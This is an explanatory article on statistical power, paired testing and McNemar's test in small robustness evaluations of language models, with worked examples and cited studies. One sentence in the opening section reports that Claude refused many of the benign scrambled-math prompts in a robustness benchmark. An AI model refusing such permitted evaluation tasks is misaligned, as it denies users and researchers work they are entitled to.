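# Statistical power and paired testing in small robustness evaluations of language models

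## Robustness tests and the role of chance

A robustness evaluation checks whether a language model still answers correctly after someone changes a question in a way that shouldn't matter. The evaluator usually starts from a benchmark, a fixed list of questions or tasks (items) with known answers. The model gets each item right or wrong. A perturbation changes an item but preserves the correct response or the method of finding it. The model answers both the original and the perturbed items, and the main result is the drop, which is accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on the perturbed versions, in percentage points.

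A robustness test might alter the school problem "A baker sells 12 rolls in the morning and 15 in the afternoon. How many rolls does she sell that day?" in several ways. A paraphrase might read "What is a baker's total for the day if 12 rolls go before noon and 15 after?" Changing the number 12 to 47 moves the answer from 27 to 62 but keeps the method the same. An irrelevant sentence, such as "Her shop opened nine years ago", adds a number that has no bearing on the sum. With a changed answer format, the model picks from four options instead of writing the number.

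Evaluators alter benchmark questions because a model with a high score may have worked the problems out, or it may have picked up patterns in its training data that happen to fit the standard wording. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) treats a drop in score after such changes as a sign of reduced trustworthiness, however good the original score. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested models on multiple-choice medical questions. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" and compared each model's scores on the original and altered versions of 68 items. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct to 57, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29.

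Some drops are harder to interpret. When a problem's numbers are changed, a wrong answer may come from faulty reasoning or just from harder arithmetic, as Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. They kept the numbers and scrambled the text of competition problems in 13 reversible ways, such as reversing the word order, and told the model how to undo the change. The strongest commercial models mostly handled this well, apart from Claude, which refused many of the prompts. Models with downloadable weights lost up to 54% of accuracy on average across the perturbations. A loss that large needs little statistical support, but a drop of five or six points on a hundred items needs more. As models become more robust, these small drops will make up a larger share of those that remain.

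### Why the sets are small

Older benchmarks often have thousands of items, but newer and more specialised ones tend to have tens or hundreds per task because good items are expensive, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. Their example is CUAD, a set of 510 legal contracts that law students labelled and attorneys reviewed at an estimated cost of $2 million. Medical evaluations also need experts' time. Bedi and colleagues started with 100 questions and kept 68 after a clinician checked the altered versions. For *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, a neuroradiologist and a radiologist wrote 85 questions on German treatment guidelines, and a neuroradiologist then rated the models' answers.

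Some perturbations also have to be written by an expert who understands the problem. For example, the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition in olympiad-style mathematics, includes edits that exploit a problem's conventions or unstated assumptions. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) uses a competition's official labelled data to predict which correct answers will survive perturbation. The data has 34 labelled rows for small models and 37 for a larger one, each covering one model on one problem.

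Software can generate variants much faster, but they add less information than their number suggests, because a model's results on variants of the same problem tend to be correlated. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, expanded 100 school problems into 4,473 tests, but the sample still contains only 100 distinct problems. The study used 100 partly to limit computation and partly to match earlier work on the same problems.

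For agents, which are models that act over many steps with software tools, the expense comes from running them. A single run of one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair, costs several hundred dollars according to *EarlyEval* (2026), and a run on the related SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. A robustness evaluation also requires running the perturbed versions of the tasks, which adds to the cost. *FlyAOC* (2026) links these costs to the fact that five influential agent benchmarks (SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld) published success rates without confidence intervals or significance tests.

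| Set | Size | Content | Source for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 15 | competition mathematics | Bowyer and colleagues |
| LiveBench | 55 per task, on average | mixed tasks, frequently renewed | Bowyer and colleagues |
| Altered medical questions | 68 | multiple choice | Bedi and colleagues |
| MLE-bench | 75 | machine-learning competitions | Bowyer and colleagues |
| School problems before expansion | 100 | arithmetic in words | Golsefid |
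| FrontierMath | about 300 | expert-written mathematics in 23 categories | Bowyer and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | software repair | Bowyer and colleagues |

Even the larger totals can mislead, since evaluators like to report results by category. Some of FrontierMath's 23 categories have fewer than three problems.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 items and then a paraphrase of each. The model gets 82 of the originals right and 76 of the paraphrases, a drop of 6 points. Behind the two totals are four groups of items:

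| | Paraphrase right | Paraphrase wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| **Original wrong** | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| **Total** | 76 | 24 | 100 |

The model lost 10 items and gained 4 under paraphrasing, a net drop of six points. Before attributing this drop to paraphrasing, the evaluator should ask how easily the numbers could have come out differently by chance.

Item-sampling noise is the variation that comes from which items happen to be in the test set. With other items of the same kind, the numbers lost and gained would have been different. Suppose the model would lose 10% and gain 4% of a very large supply of such items. In a set of 100, the number lost would then typically vary by about three either way, and the number gained by about two. A set with 7 lost and 6 gained would be unremarkable, and it would show a drop of only one point.

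The choice of tasks can matter a lot when comparing agents. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, took finished benchmark records, revealed only part of the tasks, and tested when the partial record reliably led to the same conclusion as the full one about which of two agents was better. On AppWorld, which tests agents that operate apps, 15% of the tasks were enough, while SWE-bench Verified required 90%. The study compared agents rather than wordings, but the statistics of detecting small differences are the same.

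The model might also have answered differently on a second attempt at the same text. This run-to-run noise arises partly because language models normally choose their words with some randomness, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists hardware, the task environment and the grading procedure as sources of variation. An item that a model solves 70% of the time will give different results in two runs 42% of the time, even without a perturbation. Some of the 10 lost items may be due to this noise. The 4 gained items are weak evidence of this, since a paraphrase has no obvious way of making a problem easier, although it can sometimes clear up a confusing sentence. Golsefid reduced this noise for the original tests by running them three times and averaging the results, but each model answered each perturbed test only once.

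Finally, each paraphrase was one of many that the evaluator could have used. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' accuracy on original questions with their range of accuracy across sampled sets of paraphrases. Most models did better on the originals, which supports the idea that paraphrasing has a real effect. But the score on any one set of paraphrases is a single point in such a range, and a claim about "paraphrasing" also covers wordings that nobody tested.

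### The statistical vocabulary

To draw conclusions beyond the items tested, statisticians imagine a *population* of all the items that the tested ones represent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions on a benchmark as random draws from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of possible questions. The questions then serve as evidence about the skill that the benchmark is meant to measure.

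An *effect size* is the magnitude of the difference under study, which in the example is the drop. The observed effect is 6 points, while the true effect is the drop the evaluator would find over the whole population, which nobody observes directly.

A *standard error* measures how far a result typically differs from the population value because of chance in which items are sampled. For a proportion p of correct answers on n independent items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). The original score of 82% has a standard error of √(0.82 × 0.18/100), or 3.8 points, and the score of 76% has a standard error of 4.3 points. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

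A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, which gives roughly 74.5% to 89.5% for the original score. Over many repetitions with fresh samples, about 95% of such intervals should contain the population value. People often misread the 95% as the probability that this particular interval contains it. In small samples this simple formula tends to give intervals that are too narrow, so other methods are preferable. The separate intervals for 82% and 76% also don't settle whether the drop is real, because both scores come from the same items. A proper comparison has to use the items whose results changed.

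A *null hypothesis* is the dull possibility that a test tries to rule out. Here it is that the true drop is zero, so that over the population the model would lose as many items to paraphrasing as it gains. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and the other assumptions of the test, were true. For the example it measures how often chance alone would produce a split as lopsided as 10 to 4. A small p-value means that the data would be surprising in a world without an effect. It does not give the probability that there is no effect, a misreading that Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues (2020) warn against in *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?*

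By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. Any such rule allows two kinds of error. A *false positive* is finding an effect where the population has none, which at the 0.05 threshold happens in up to about one in twenty tests of harmless perturbations. A *false negative* is failing to detect an effect that exists, and small sets are especially prone to this error. *Statistical power* is the probability of detecting a true effect of a stated size.

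### Whether a benchmark is a sample of anything

Benchmark developers write their items or collect those they can find, and then publish the list. They do not draw the items at random from a population, though the reasoning above assumes they do. One can object that the list is itself what the evaluator set out to measure, and that standard errors for it are meaningless.

This objection is old in social science. *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (Berk and Freedman, 2001) discusses a researcher with data on the women now living in one shelter for victims of abuse. If the researcher uses the data only to plan for those residents, the data cover the whole population and there is no sampling error to estimate. If the researcher instead treats the residents as a random sample of all the women who might have come to the shelter, that population is hypothetical, and Berk and Freedman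 write that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary."

The mathematics supports their view of the complete list. For a simple random sample of n units from a finite population of N, the squared standard error includes a factor of 1 − n/N, as Hirschauer and colleagues explain. When the sample is the entire population, this factor is zero and so is the standard error. On this view, the example contains no item-sampling noise, and the 10 items lost and 4 gained are exact counts for these 100 items.

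Even if a benchmark's items are treated as fixed, scores can vary between runs because the model may answer the same item differently. Ye (2026) analyses this case in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*. A repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems, so the only noise comes from the model's inconsistency on each problem, not from differences in difficulty between problems. In the extreme case, a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half scores 50% on every run, but the ordinary formula would still give a standard error of 5 percentage points for a set of 100 problems.

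The objection is correct about a fixed list, but how much it matters depends on what the evaluator claims. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public, where a learner who only wants to pass needs to know only those questions. Few robustness evaluations are like that. Bedi and colleagues concluded from their 68 questions that the results challenge claims that AI is ready for autonomous clinical use, and clinical use consists almost entirely of cases outside the 68. A statement that a model "is fragile under paraphrase" is also a claim about questions outside the list.

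NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the listed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider body of similar questions. Intervals are wider for generalized accuracy, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A poorly calculated interval can be wrong for both. Ye cites work by Zhou and colleagues on code problems that models attempted repeatedly, where pooling all the answers gave an interval about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set and about half as wide as it should have been for new problems.

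This reply shows why an evaluator needs a population but does not supply one, and on this Berk and Freedman still have a point. The formulas assume independent draws, and even modest dependence can make them inaccurate. In one of Berk and Freedman's simulations, where each outcome influenced the next, the correct standard error was about 50% larger than the textbook figure. Items that share an author or a topic may also depend on each other. More seriously, a standard error measures only random sampling variation, not bias in how the items were chosen. It is sensible to do as Hirschauer and colleagues ask, which is to state the population the claim concerns and argue that the items can be treated as a random sample of it.

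Testing only items that a model first answered correctly can bias a robustness test, because accuracy on those items can only stay level or fall. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* labels only pairs of model and problem where accuracy on the original was 100%, which suits its purpose of predicting when a correct answer will break. If the evaluator in the worked example kept only the 82 items that the model first got right, the 4 gains would be excluded and the same answers would show a drop of 12 points instead of 6.

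## Paired tests on the same items

In the worked example, one model answered 100 problems and then a paraphrase of each, scoring 82% and 76%. If the 100 problems happen to be easy, both scores will be high and the difference between them will barely change. A paired test takes advantage of this by comparing results item by item, so it can usually detect smaller drops than a test that compares only the two averages.

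### The variance of a paired difference

Let A equal 1 if the model gets an original item right and 0 otherwise, and let B be the same for the paraphrase. The difference A − B is 1 for a lost item, −1 for a gained item and 0 for an unchanged item. The drop in accuracy is the average of these differences, so its standard error depends on how much they vary.

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. For any item, the distance of A − B from its mean is the distance of A from its own mean minus the distance of B from its own mean. Squaring this gives the squared distance of A, plus the squared distance of B, minus twice the product of the two distances. Averaging over all items gives

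Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average product of the two distances. It is positive when the model tends to get the same items right in both conditions. For right-or-wrong scores, it equals the share of items right in both conditions minus the product of the two scores, which here is 0.72 − 0.82 × 0.76, or 0.097. The two variances are 0.82 × 0.18 and 0.76 × 0.24, which add up to 0.330. Subtracting twice the covariance leaves 0.136. Dividing by 100 items and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.7 points for the drop. Without the covariance, it would be 5.7 points.

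*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter formula for the same quantity. The paper compares a model with faster or compressed versions of itself, but the formula also applies to perturbations. The squared difference is 1 for every discordant pair and 0 for every other item. The variance is therefore the share of items lost plus the share gained, minus the square of the drop in accuracy: 0.10 + 0.04 − 0.06², or 0.136 again. The variance doesn't depend on whether the model got the unchanged items right or wrong.

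Results from two runs on the same items are correlated because some items are harder than others, and paraphrasing leaves most of that difficulty unchanged. If results on the originals and paraphrases were independent, scores of 82% and 76% would produce about 33 discordant pairs, but the example has 14. Miller shows that the covariance comes entirely from shared difficulty, since the random variation in one answer is independent of that in another. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), which tested six models on altered French questions, found that correct answers turned wrong mostly where the model had given its top two options similar probabilities. Answers usually stayed the same where one option was much more probable than the others.

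When the two conditions have equal variances, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a proportion equal to the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Miller puts the reduction at one third for that correlation, but the formula gives one half. The correlation in the worked example is 0.59, so an unpaired comparison would need about 240 items in each condition to reach the same standard error.

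Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured how much pairing reduces the number of items needed, using item-by-item scores of five open models on four benchmarks. For each of the 40 possible comparisons between two models, Kotawala calculated how many items each design would need to detect the observed gap with 80% power. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired design. Half of the ratios fell between 1.60 and 2.75, and the full range was 1.33 to 5.39.

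These comparisons were between different models, and one model's answers to two wordings of the same item should agree more often. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) offers some support for this. For models compressed to save memory, the paired design needed about 4.2 times fewer items to show that a compressed model was as accurate as its original, and 14.7 times fewer on one benchmark. A perturbation that scrambles the text will probably change the results more than compression does, which will make the saving smaller. But pairing only requires the evaluator to keep the result of each item.

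### Three tests of the same result

Of the 100 items in the example, the model got 72 right in both conditions, 10 right only in the original wording, 4 right only in the paraphrase, and 14 wrong in both. An unpaired test doesn't use this item-by-item breakdown. It divides the 6-point drop by the larger standard error of 5.7, which gives a ratio of 1.04 and a p-value of 0.30. This calculation would be correct if the paraphrases came from a different 100 problems.

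McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the discordant pairs. If paraphrasing makes no difference on average, a discordant pair is as likely to be a loss as a gain. The test statistic is

(lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = (10 − 4)² / 14 = 2.57.

Under the null hypothesis, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. The p-value is 0.11. The statistic is closely related to the paired variance. When the true drop is zero, the squared drop in the variance formula is also zero, so the variance equals the flip rate, here 0.14.

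The exact test avoids the approximation by treating the 14 discordant pairs as 14 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of four or fewer heads is 1,471 in 16,384, or 0.090. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives p = 0.18.

| Test | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | drop of 6 points over a standard error of 5.7 | 0.30 |
| McNemar, chi-squared | 6² / 14 | 0.11 |
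| McNemar, mid-p | exact p-value minus the probability of a 10–4 split | 0.12 |
| McNemar, exact | 14 coin tosses, 4 or fewer heads, doubled | 0.18 |

None of these p-values is below 0.05, so the choice of test doesn't change the conclusion here, though it often can in larger sets. Kübler and colleagues ran a version of Llama-3.1 8B that kept part of its working memory at lower precision, and its accuracy over 25,282 questions fell by 0.79 points. An unpaired two-sided test on the two scores would give a p-value of about 0.07, while their paired test gave one below 0.0001.

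### Choosing a version of McNemar's test

The chi-squared and exact p-values differ because the number of lost items is always a whole number. The exact test counts the full probability of the observed split. A 10–4 split has a probability of 0.061 in each direction, so the two directions together contribute 0.122 of the exact p-value of 0.18.

 

The smooth chi-squared curve in effect counts about half of the observed split's probability. The mid-p version counts exactly half, which is why its result of 0.12 is so close to the chi-squared result.

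The exact test is also stricter than its nominal significance level because the counts are whole numbers. With 14 discordant pairs, a split of 11 to 3 gives p = 0.057 and the next possible split, 12 to 2, gives p = 0.013. An evaluator who requires p below 0.05 therefore needs a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, which chance produces 1.3% of the time.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false positive rates of different versions of McNemar's test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, the size of many robustness evaluations. At a significance threshold of 5%, the exact test's rate averaged 2.0%, and only 0.9% with 30 pairs or fewer. The chi-squared test averaged 4.3%. It exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never went above 5.4%. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The scenarios include many extreme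 success rates, so the averages in practice are probably closer to 5%.

Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact test. That seems too strong, since only the exact test guarantees the limit on false positives, and some evaluators will want that guarantee before they report that a model is fragile. For most small evaluations, mid-p is the better default. A convenient rule, used in *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, is to switch from chi-squared to mid-p when there are fewer than 20 discordant pairs.

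The evaluator should choose between the chi-squared and exact versions of the test before seeing the results, because the two can disagree about significance even in large sets. Kotawala found such a case on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, where two models differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 items. The chi-squared p-value was 0.049 and the exact one was 0.054. These are practically the same evidence, but they fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold.

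Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided exact test, which tests only for losses and halves the p-value, to 0.09 in the worked example. This is reasonable if the evaluator decided in advance to count a gain as no effect, but not if they chose it because a two-sided test was not significant.

### The six-pair minimum

If all k discordant pairs are losses, the two-sided exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, which is 0.0625 for five pairs and 0.031 for six. The exact test therefore cannot give a p-value below 0.05 with fewer than six discordant pairs, however many items the set contains.

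| Discordant pairs | Least lopsided split with p below 0.05 | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 0.0625 at best |
| 6 | 6–0 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 8–0 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 8–1 | 0.039 |
| 14 | 12–2 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 15–5 | 0.041 |

The same limit applies to the net loss. If a model loses five more items than it gains, the p-value is at least 0.0625, and for the same net loss it rises with each item gained. A drop of less than 6 points on 100 items, or less than 12 points on 50 items, therefore cannot be significant in this test.

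This allows a rough check of published totals. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57 out of 68, a net loss of six. It could have gained at most the five questions it first got wrong. The exact p-value is 0.031 if it gained none, 0.07 if it gained one and 0.21 if it gained all five. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 55 to 29, and even the least favourable split, 39 lost and 13 gained, gives a p-value below 0.001.

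The other versions need fewer unanimous pairs. Five are enough for mid-p (p = 0.031) and four for chi-squared (p = 0.046), though few people would want to base a claim on four items.

Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, which tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash can stand in for human raters of a customer-service voice agent. They inserted six kinds of defect, such as noise or clipped sound, into good recordings. The model and three people rated each clip on eight qualities, which gave 48 combinations of defect and quality with seven or eight clips each. A judge counted as detecting a defect if the rating was at least one point lower than for the undamaged recording.

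Sayyad and colleagues first compared the detection rates as though the model and the people had rated separate clips, and found a significant difference in 7 of the 48 combinations. Only two of the seven remained significant under an exact McNemar test. In both, the people detected the defect in all eight clips and the model detected it in none. Three others had five discordant pairs each, all in the same direction, which gives p = 0.0625. The remaining two had four each, also all in the same direction, which gives p = 0.125.

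The paired test produced fewer findings here because it was an exact test on so few clips. Pairing did not reduce the variance, since one of the judges detected nothing in each of the seven combinations and the covariance was therefore zero. A mid-p test would have kept the three combinations with five discordant pairs, all in the same direction, giving five findings instead of two. Because the count depends this much on the version of the test, those three combinations are worth testing again with more clips.

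### Graded scores

Some evaluations grade answers on a scale, such as marks out of ten. The evaluator then takes the difference between the two scores on each item and analyzes those differences, commonly with one of three methods.

A paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error (the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n) and compares the ratio with a t distribution. It works well if the differences are roughly normal or the set is large.

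A permutation test assumes that, if the perturbation has no effect, the two scores on an item could just as easily have been swapped. The evaluator randomly flips the signs of the per-item differences many times, and the p-value is the share of rounds in which the average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one. With right-or-wrong scores, this is the same as the exact McNemar test.

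A paired bootstrap draws items at random from the set, with replacement, until it has a new set of the same size. Each item keeps both of its scores, so the evaluator can compute the average difference across the new set. After repeating this thousands of times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the average differences as a confidence interval and checks whether it contains zero.

Suppose that, after paraphrasing, three of eight answers lose two marks, three lose one, one is unchanged and one gains a mark, for an average loss of one mark. The paired t-test gives p = 0.03. The permutation test gives p = 0.08, since 10 of the 128 ways of assigning signs to the seven non-zero differences are at least as extreme as the observed result. If the evaluator counts only that six answers got worse and one got better, an exact sign test gives p = 0.125. The permutation result is safer than the t-test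 here because eight items are too few to check whether the differences are normally distributed.

Kübler and colleagues likewise found that converting graded scores into wins and losses discards useful information, and they recommend the permutation test. Kotawala recommends the paired bootstrap, which had a false-positive rate within one percentage point of 5% in simulations. Those simulations used 500 items, so they offer little evidence about how the test performs with 30.

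### The drop and the flip rate

The drop subtracts gains from losses, while the flip rate adds them together. The worked example has a drop of 6 points and a flip rate of 14%. If the model had lost 10 items and gained 10, the drop would be zero and the flip rate 20%. Kübler and colleagues connect the two with the formula

drop = flip rate × (2q − 1),

where q is the share of flips that are losses. With q = 10/14, this gives 0.14 × 0.43, or 0.06.

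*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to flips, the individual answers that change when a model is compressed. Compressed models often kept their accuracy even though many answers changed. Singh later examined 1,707 comparisons between models and their compressed versions. In 145 of them, the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

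Perturbations can also change many individual answers while barely changing average accuracy. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making small changes to questions, tested mistakes that a real user might make. One of them, involving easily confused words, left every model's accuracy almost unchanged but changed about fifty of each model's answers. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) added meaningless words to the context and also found average changes near zero, while its measure of instability on individual questions reached 13.6%. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), the original answers and the majority answers across paraphrases sometimes had the same accuracy but disagreed on as many as 23% of questions.

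A report that gives only the drop would leave out all of this. A user who rewords a question and gets a wrong answer is not helped when somebody else's rewording turns a wrong answer into a right one.

The same net drop is also harder to establish when more items flip between correct and incorrect. A net loss of six items has an exact p-value of 0.031 if 6 items are lost and none gained, 0.18 if 10 are lost and 4 gained, and about 0.39 if 20 are lost and 14 gained.

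A high flip rate does not by itself show that a perturbation had an effect. Run-to-run noise also causes flips, so the evaluator needs a second run on the original items as a control. Kübler and colleagues argue that the flip rate has no natural value to use as a null hypothesis, whereas an even balance of losses and gains is an obvious one. Two of their compressed models had almost the same flip rate, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the one at 9.0% had lost accuracy.

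Papers also define flips differently. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts only changes from right to wrong, which would make the rate in the worked example 10% instead of 14%. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) counts every change of answer, including a change from one wrong answer to another. Two of the models it tested had flip rates of about 19.5%, but one dropped by 6 points and the other by 8. Rates from different papers are comparable only if the definitions match.

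### When pairing fails

Pairing assumes that the answer in the key is still correct for the perturbed item. If a paraphrase leaves out a number, the model will almost certainly answer incorrectly, and the evaluator will count the mistake as fragility. A few such items can greatly affect the result. If three of the ten losses in the example came from faulty paraphrases, the split without them would be 7 to 4, with an exact p-value of 0.55.

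Errors of this kind can be hard to notice. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, tested models on Planetarium, a benchmark in which a model translates planning problems into formal code. Two faults in how the benchmark produced its text caused a mismatch between the text and the reference solution in 58 of their 300 sampled problems. Software that rewrites questions for a robustness test could introduce the same sort of fault into one side of every pair, although Planetarium itself is not such a test.

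Sometimes the perturbation changes the content by design. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn medical cases into conversations and summaries, and they note that these formats may hide or play down clinical information. A different treatment recommendation might then be sensible, because the case itself has changed. In their human comparison, no rater saw two versions of the same case. This prevented raters from recognising a case, but it also means that differences between raters do not cancel out when versions are compared.

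Evaluators can check the pairs before running any model. *Fragile Reasoning* discarded ambiguous pairs while building its set of 677, and *perturber* had a separate model judge whether each of its published examples kept its meaning. Evaluators also need to check that the recorded trials match across conditions. *Compress and Forget* (2026), a study of compressed models, confirmed this for all 23,075 of its trials before using McNemar's test.

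The scoring must also be the same in both conditions. Singh changed only the rule for extracting a final answer from one model's output, and measured accuracy rose from 23% to 57%. A perturbation that changes how the model formats its answer could similarly cause a large drop in measured accuracy without affecting its reasoning.

Discarding items after seeing the results is more dangerous, because it can change the ratio of losses to gains. If an evaluator checks only the lost items for faulty paraphrases, they will remove losses but leave equally faulty items elsewhere, so the drop will look too small. Keeping only the items that the model first got right removes every gain, which makes the drop look too large. In the worked example, removing the four gains lowers the exact p-value from 0.18 to 0.002.

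Refusals and timeouts raise the same problem. Deleting every pair in which the model refused the perturbed version removes failures that the perturbation may have caused. Scoring refusals as wrong keeps every pair but counts refusals together with reasoning errors, so the evaluator should choose the rule in advance and report the number of refusals separately.

Selecting items is less harmful when it relies on separate runs. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on the 12,032 questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark and found 5,604 whose result never changed. They suggest leaving such questions out of later comparisons, since running them takes compute and gives almost no information about whether accuracy has fallen. The test remains usable because the selection does not favour losses over gains. But the drop in percentage points will be larger on the reduced set, and the evaluator shouldn't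 present it as the drop on the full benchmark.

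## Statistical power and the smallest drop a test can detect

In the worked example, a model lost 6 points when an evaluator paraphrased 100 problems, but the drop was not significant under any version of McNemar's test. The evaluator could have estimated the chance of a nonsignificant result beforehand by calculating the test's statistical power. If the true drop is 6 points, a paired test on 100 items like these detects it about 37% of the time, so most such evaluations would report no significant drop.

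A test's power, the probability that it detects a real effect, depends on the size of that effect. With the same 100 items, a test would almost always detect a 30-point drop but almost never a half-point drop. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power at the effect size they care about, which means they accept missing one in five real effects of that size.

### How many items a given drop requires

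Let δ be the true drop, n the number of items, and σ the standard deviation of the item differences. In the worked example, σ² is the flip rate minus the squared drop, which is 0.136, and the standard error of the drop, σ/√n, is 3.7 points.

At the 5% level, an observed drop is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means more than about 7.2 points. Now suppose the evaluator could repeat the evaluation many times with fresh items. The observed drops would form a roughly normal distribution centred on δ. If δ sat exactly on the 7.2-point threshold, half of the repeats would be significant. For 80% of them to be significant, δ has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So

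δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√n,

and solving for n gives the sample-size formula

n = (z for significance + z for power)² × σ² / δ².

The square of the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 is about 7.85. Detecting a 6-point drop then requires 7.85 × 0.136 / 0.06², or about 300 items, three times as many as the evaluator had. Raising the power to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and increases the requirement to about 400 items.

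The same calculation in reverse gives the 37%. With 100 items, a true drop of 6 points is 1.62 standard errors from zero, which is 0.34 short of the 1.96 threshold. In a normal distribution, 37% of values lie more than 0.34 standard deviations above the mean.

Because the formula divides by the square of the drop, the number of items needed rises quickly as the drop gets smaller. At the same flip rate of 14%, detecting a 3-point drop takes about 1,200 items. Miller calculates that a 3-point difference takes 969 items under different assumptions (graded scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two conditions), and concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. His variance of 1/9 repeats the slip described in the previous section. The stated assumptions give 1/12, and therefore 727 items. His advice is still fairly sound, since right-or-wrong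 scores often vary more than his example assumes.

The formula also works on real data. Kotawala took three pairs of models whose accuracy differed by 6 to 10 points, calculated the number of items each comparison needed for 80% power, and drew 1,000 random samples of that size from the full results. McNemar's test was significant in 80% to 83% of the samples.

### The minimum detectable drop

Often the number of items is fixed, because the benchmark already exists or the budget has run out. The evaluator can then use the first of the two equations to find the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true drop that the test would detect 80% of the time. For the 100-item design, it is about 10 points.

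The minimum detectable effect is larger than the smallest drop that can be significant. On 100 items with this flip rate, an observed drop of 8 points would be significant under the chi-squared test, but the test would detect a true drop of 8 points only about 59% of the time, because chance would push the observed drop below the threshold in the remaining cases. The gap can be wider in smaller sets. With 60 items, the smallest drop that can be significant under the exact test is 10 points, or six losses and no gains. If a perturbation truly broke 10% of items and fixed none, the exact test would detect the drop only 56% of the time.

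The table below gives the minimum detectable drop in percentage points, at 80% power and the 5% significance level. The calculation accounts for σ² shrinking slightly as the drop grows.

| Items | Flip rate 5% | Flip rate 14% | Flip rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | none | 29* |
| 50 | none | 14* | 20 |
| 100 | none | 10 | 15 |
| 200 | 4.3* | 7.3 | 11 |
| 500 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.8 |

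"None" means that the formula gives a drop larger than the flip rate, which is impossible because the drop cannot exceed the share of items whose results change. With 100 items and a flip rate of 5%, the exact test would be significant only 38% of the time, even if every change were from correct to incorrect.

An asterisk marks designs that expect ten or fewer discordant pairs, where the normal approximation is poor and usually too optimistic. For 50 items at 14%, the formula gives a detectable drop of 14 points. But even if every change is a loss, the exact test has only 72% power, because about a quarter of such samples contain fewer than six discordant pairs. For 20 items at 30%, the exact test's power is at most 58%.

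Simulation works better in these cases. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure that works for any test. The evaluator assumes a rate of losses and a rate of gains, simulates thousands of sets of the planned size, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often the result is significant. Power also depends on the test, and in the worked example it is about 27% for the exact test instead of 37%. The difference is smaller in larger sets, but it remains. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items, designed for 80% power, the exact test typically reached 76% and the chi-squared and mid-p tests 79%.

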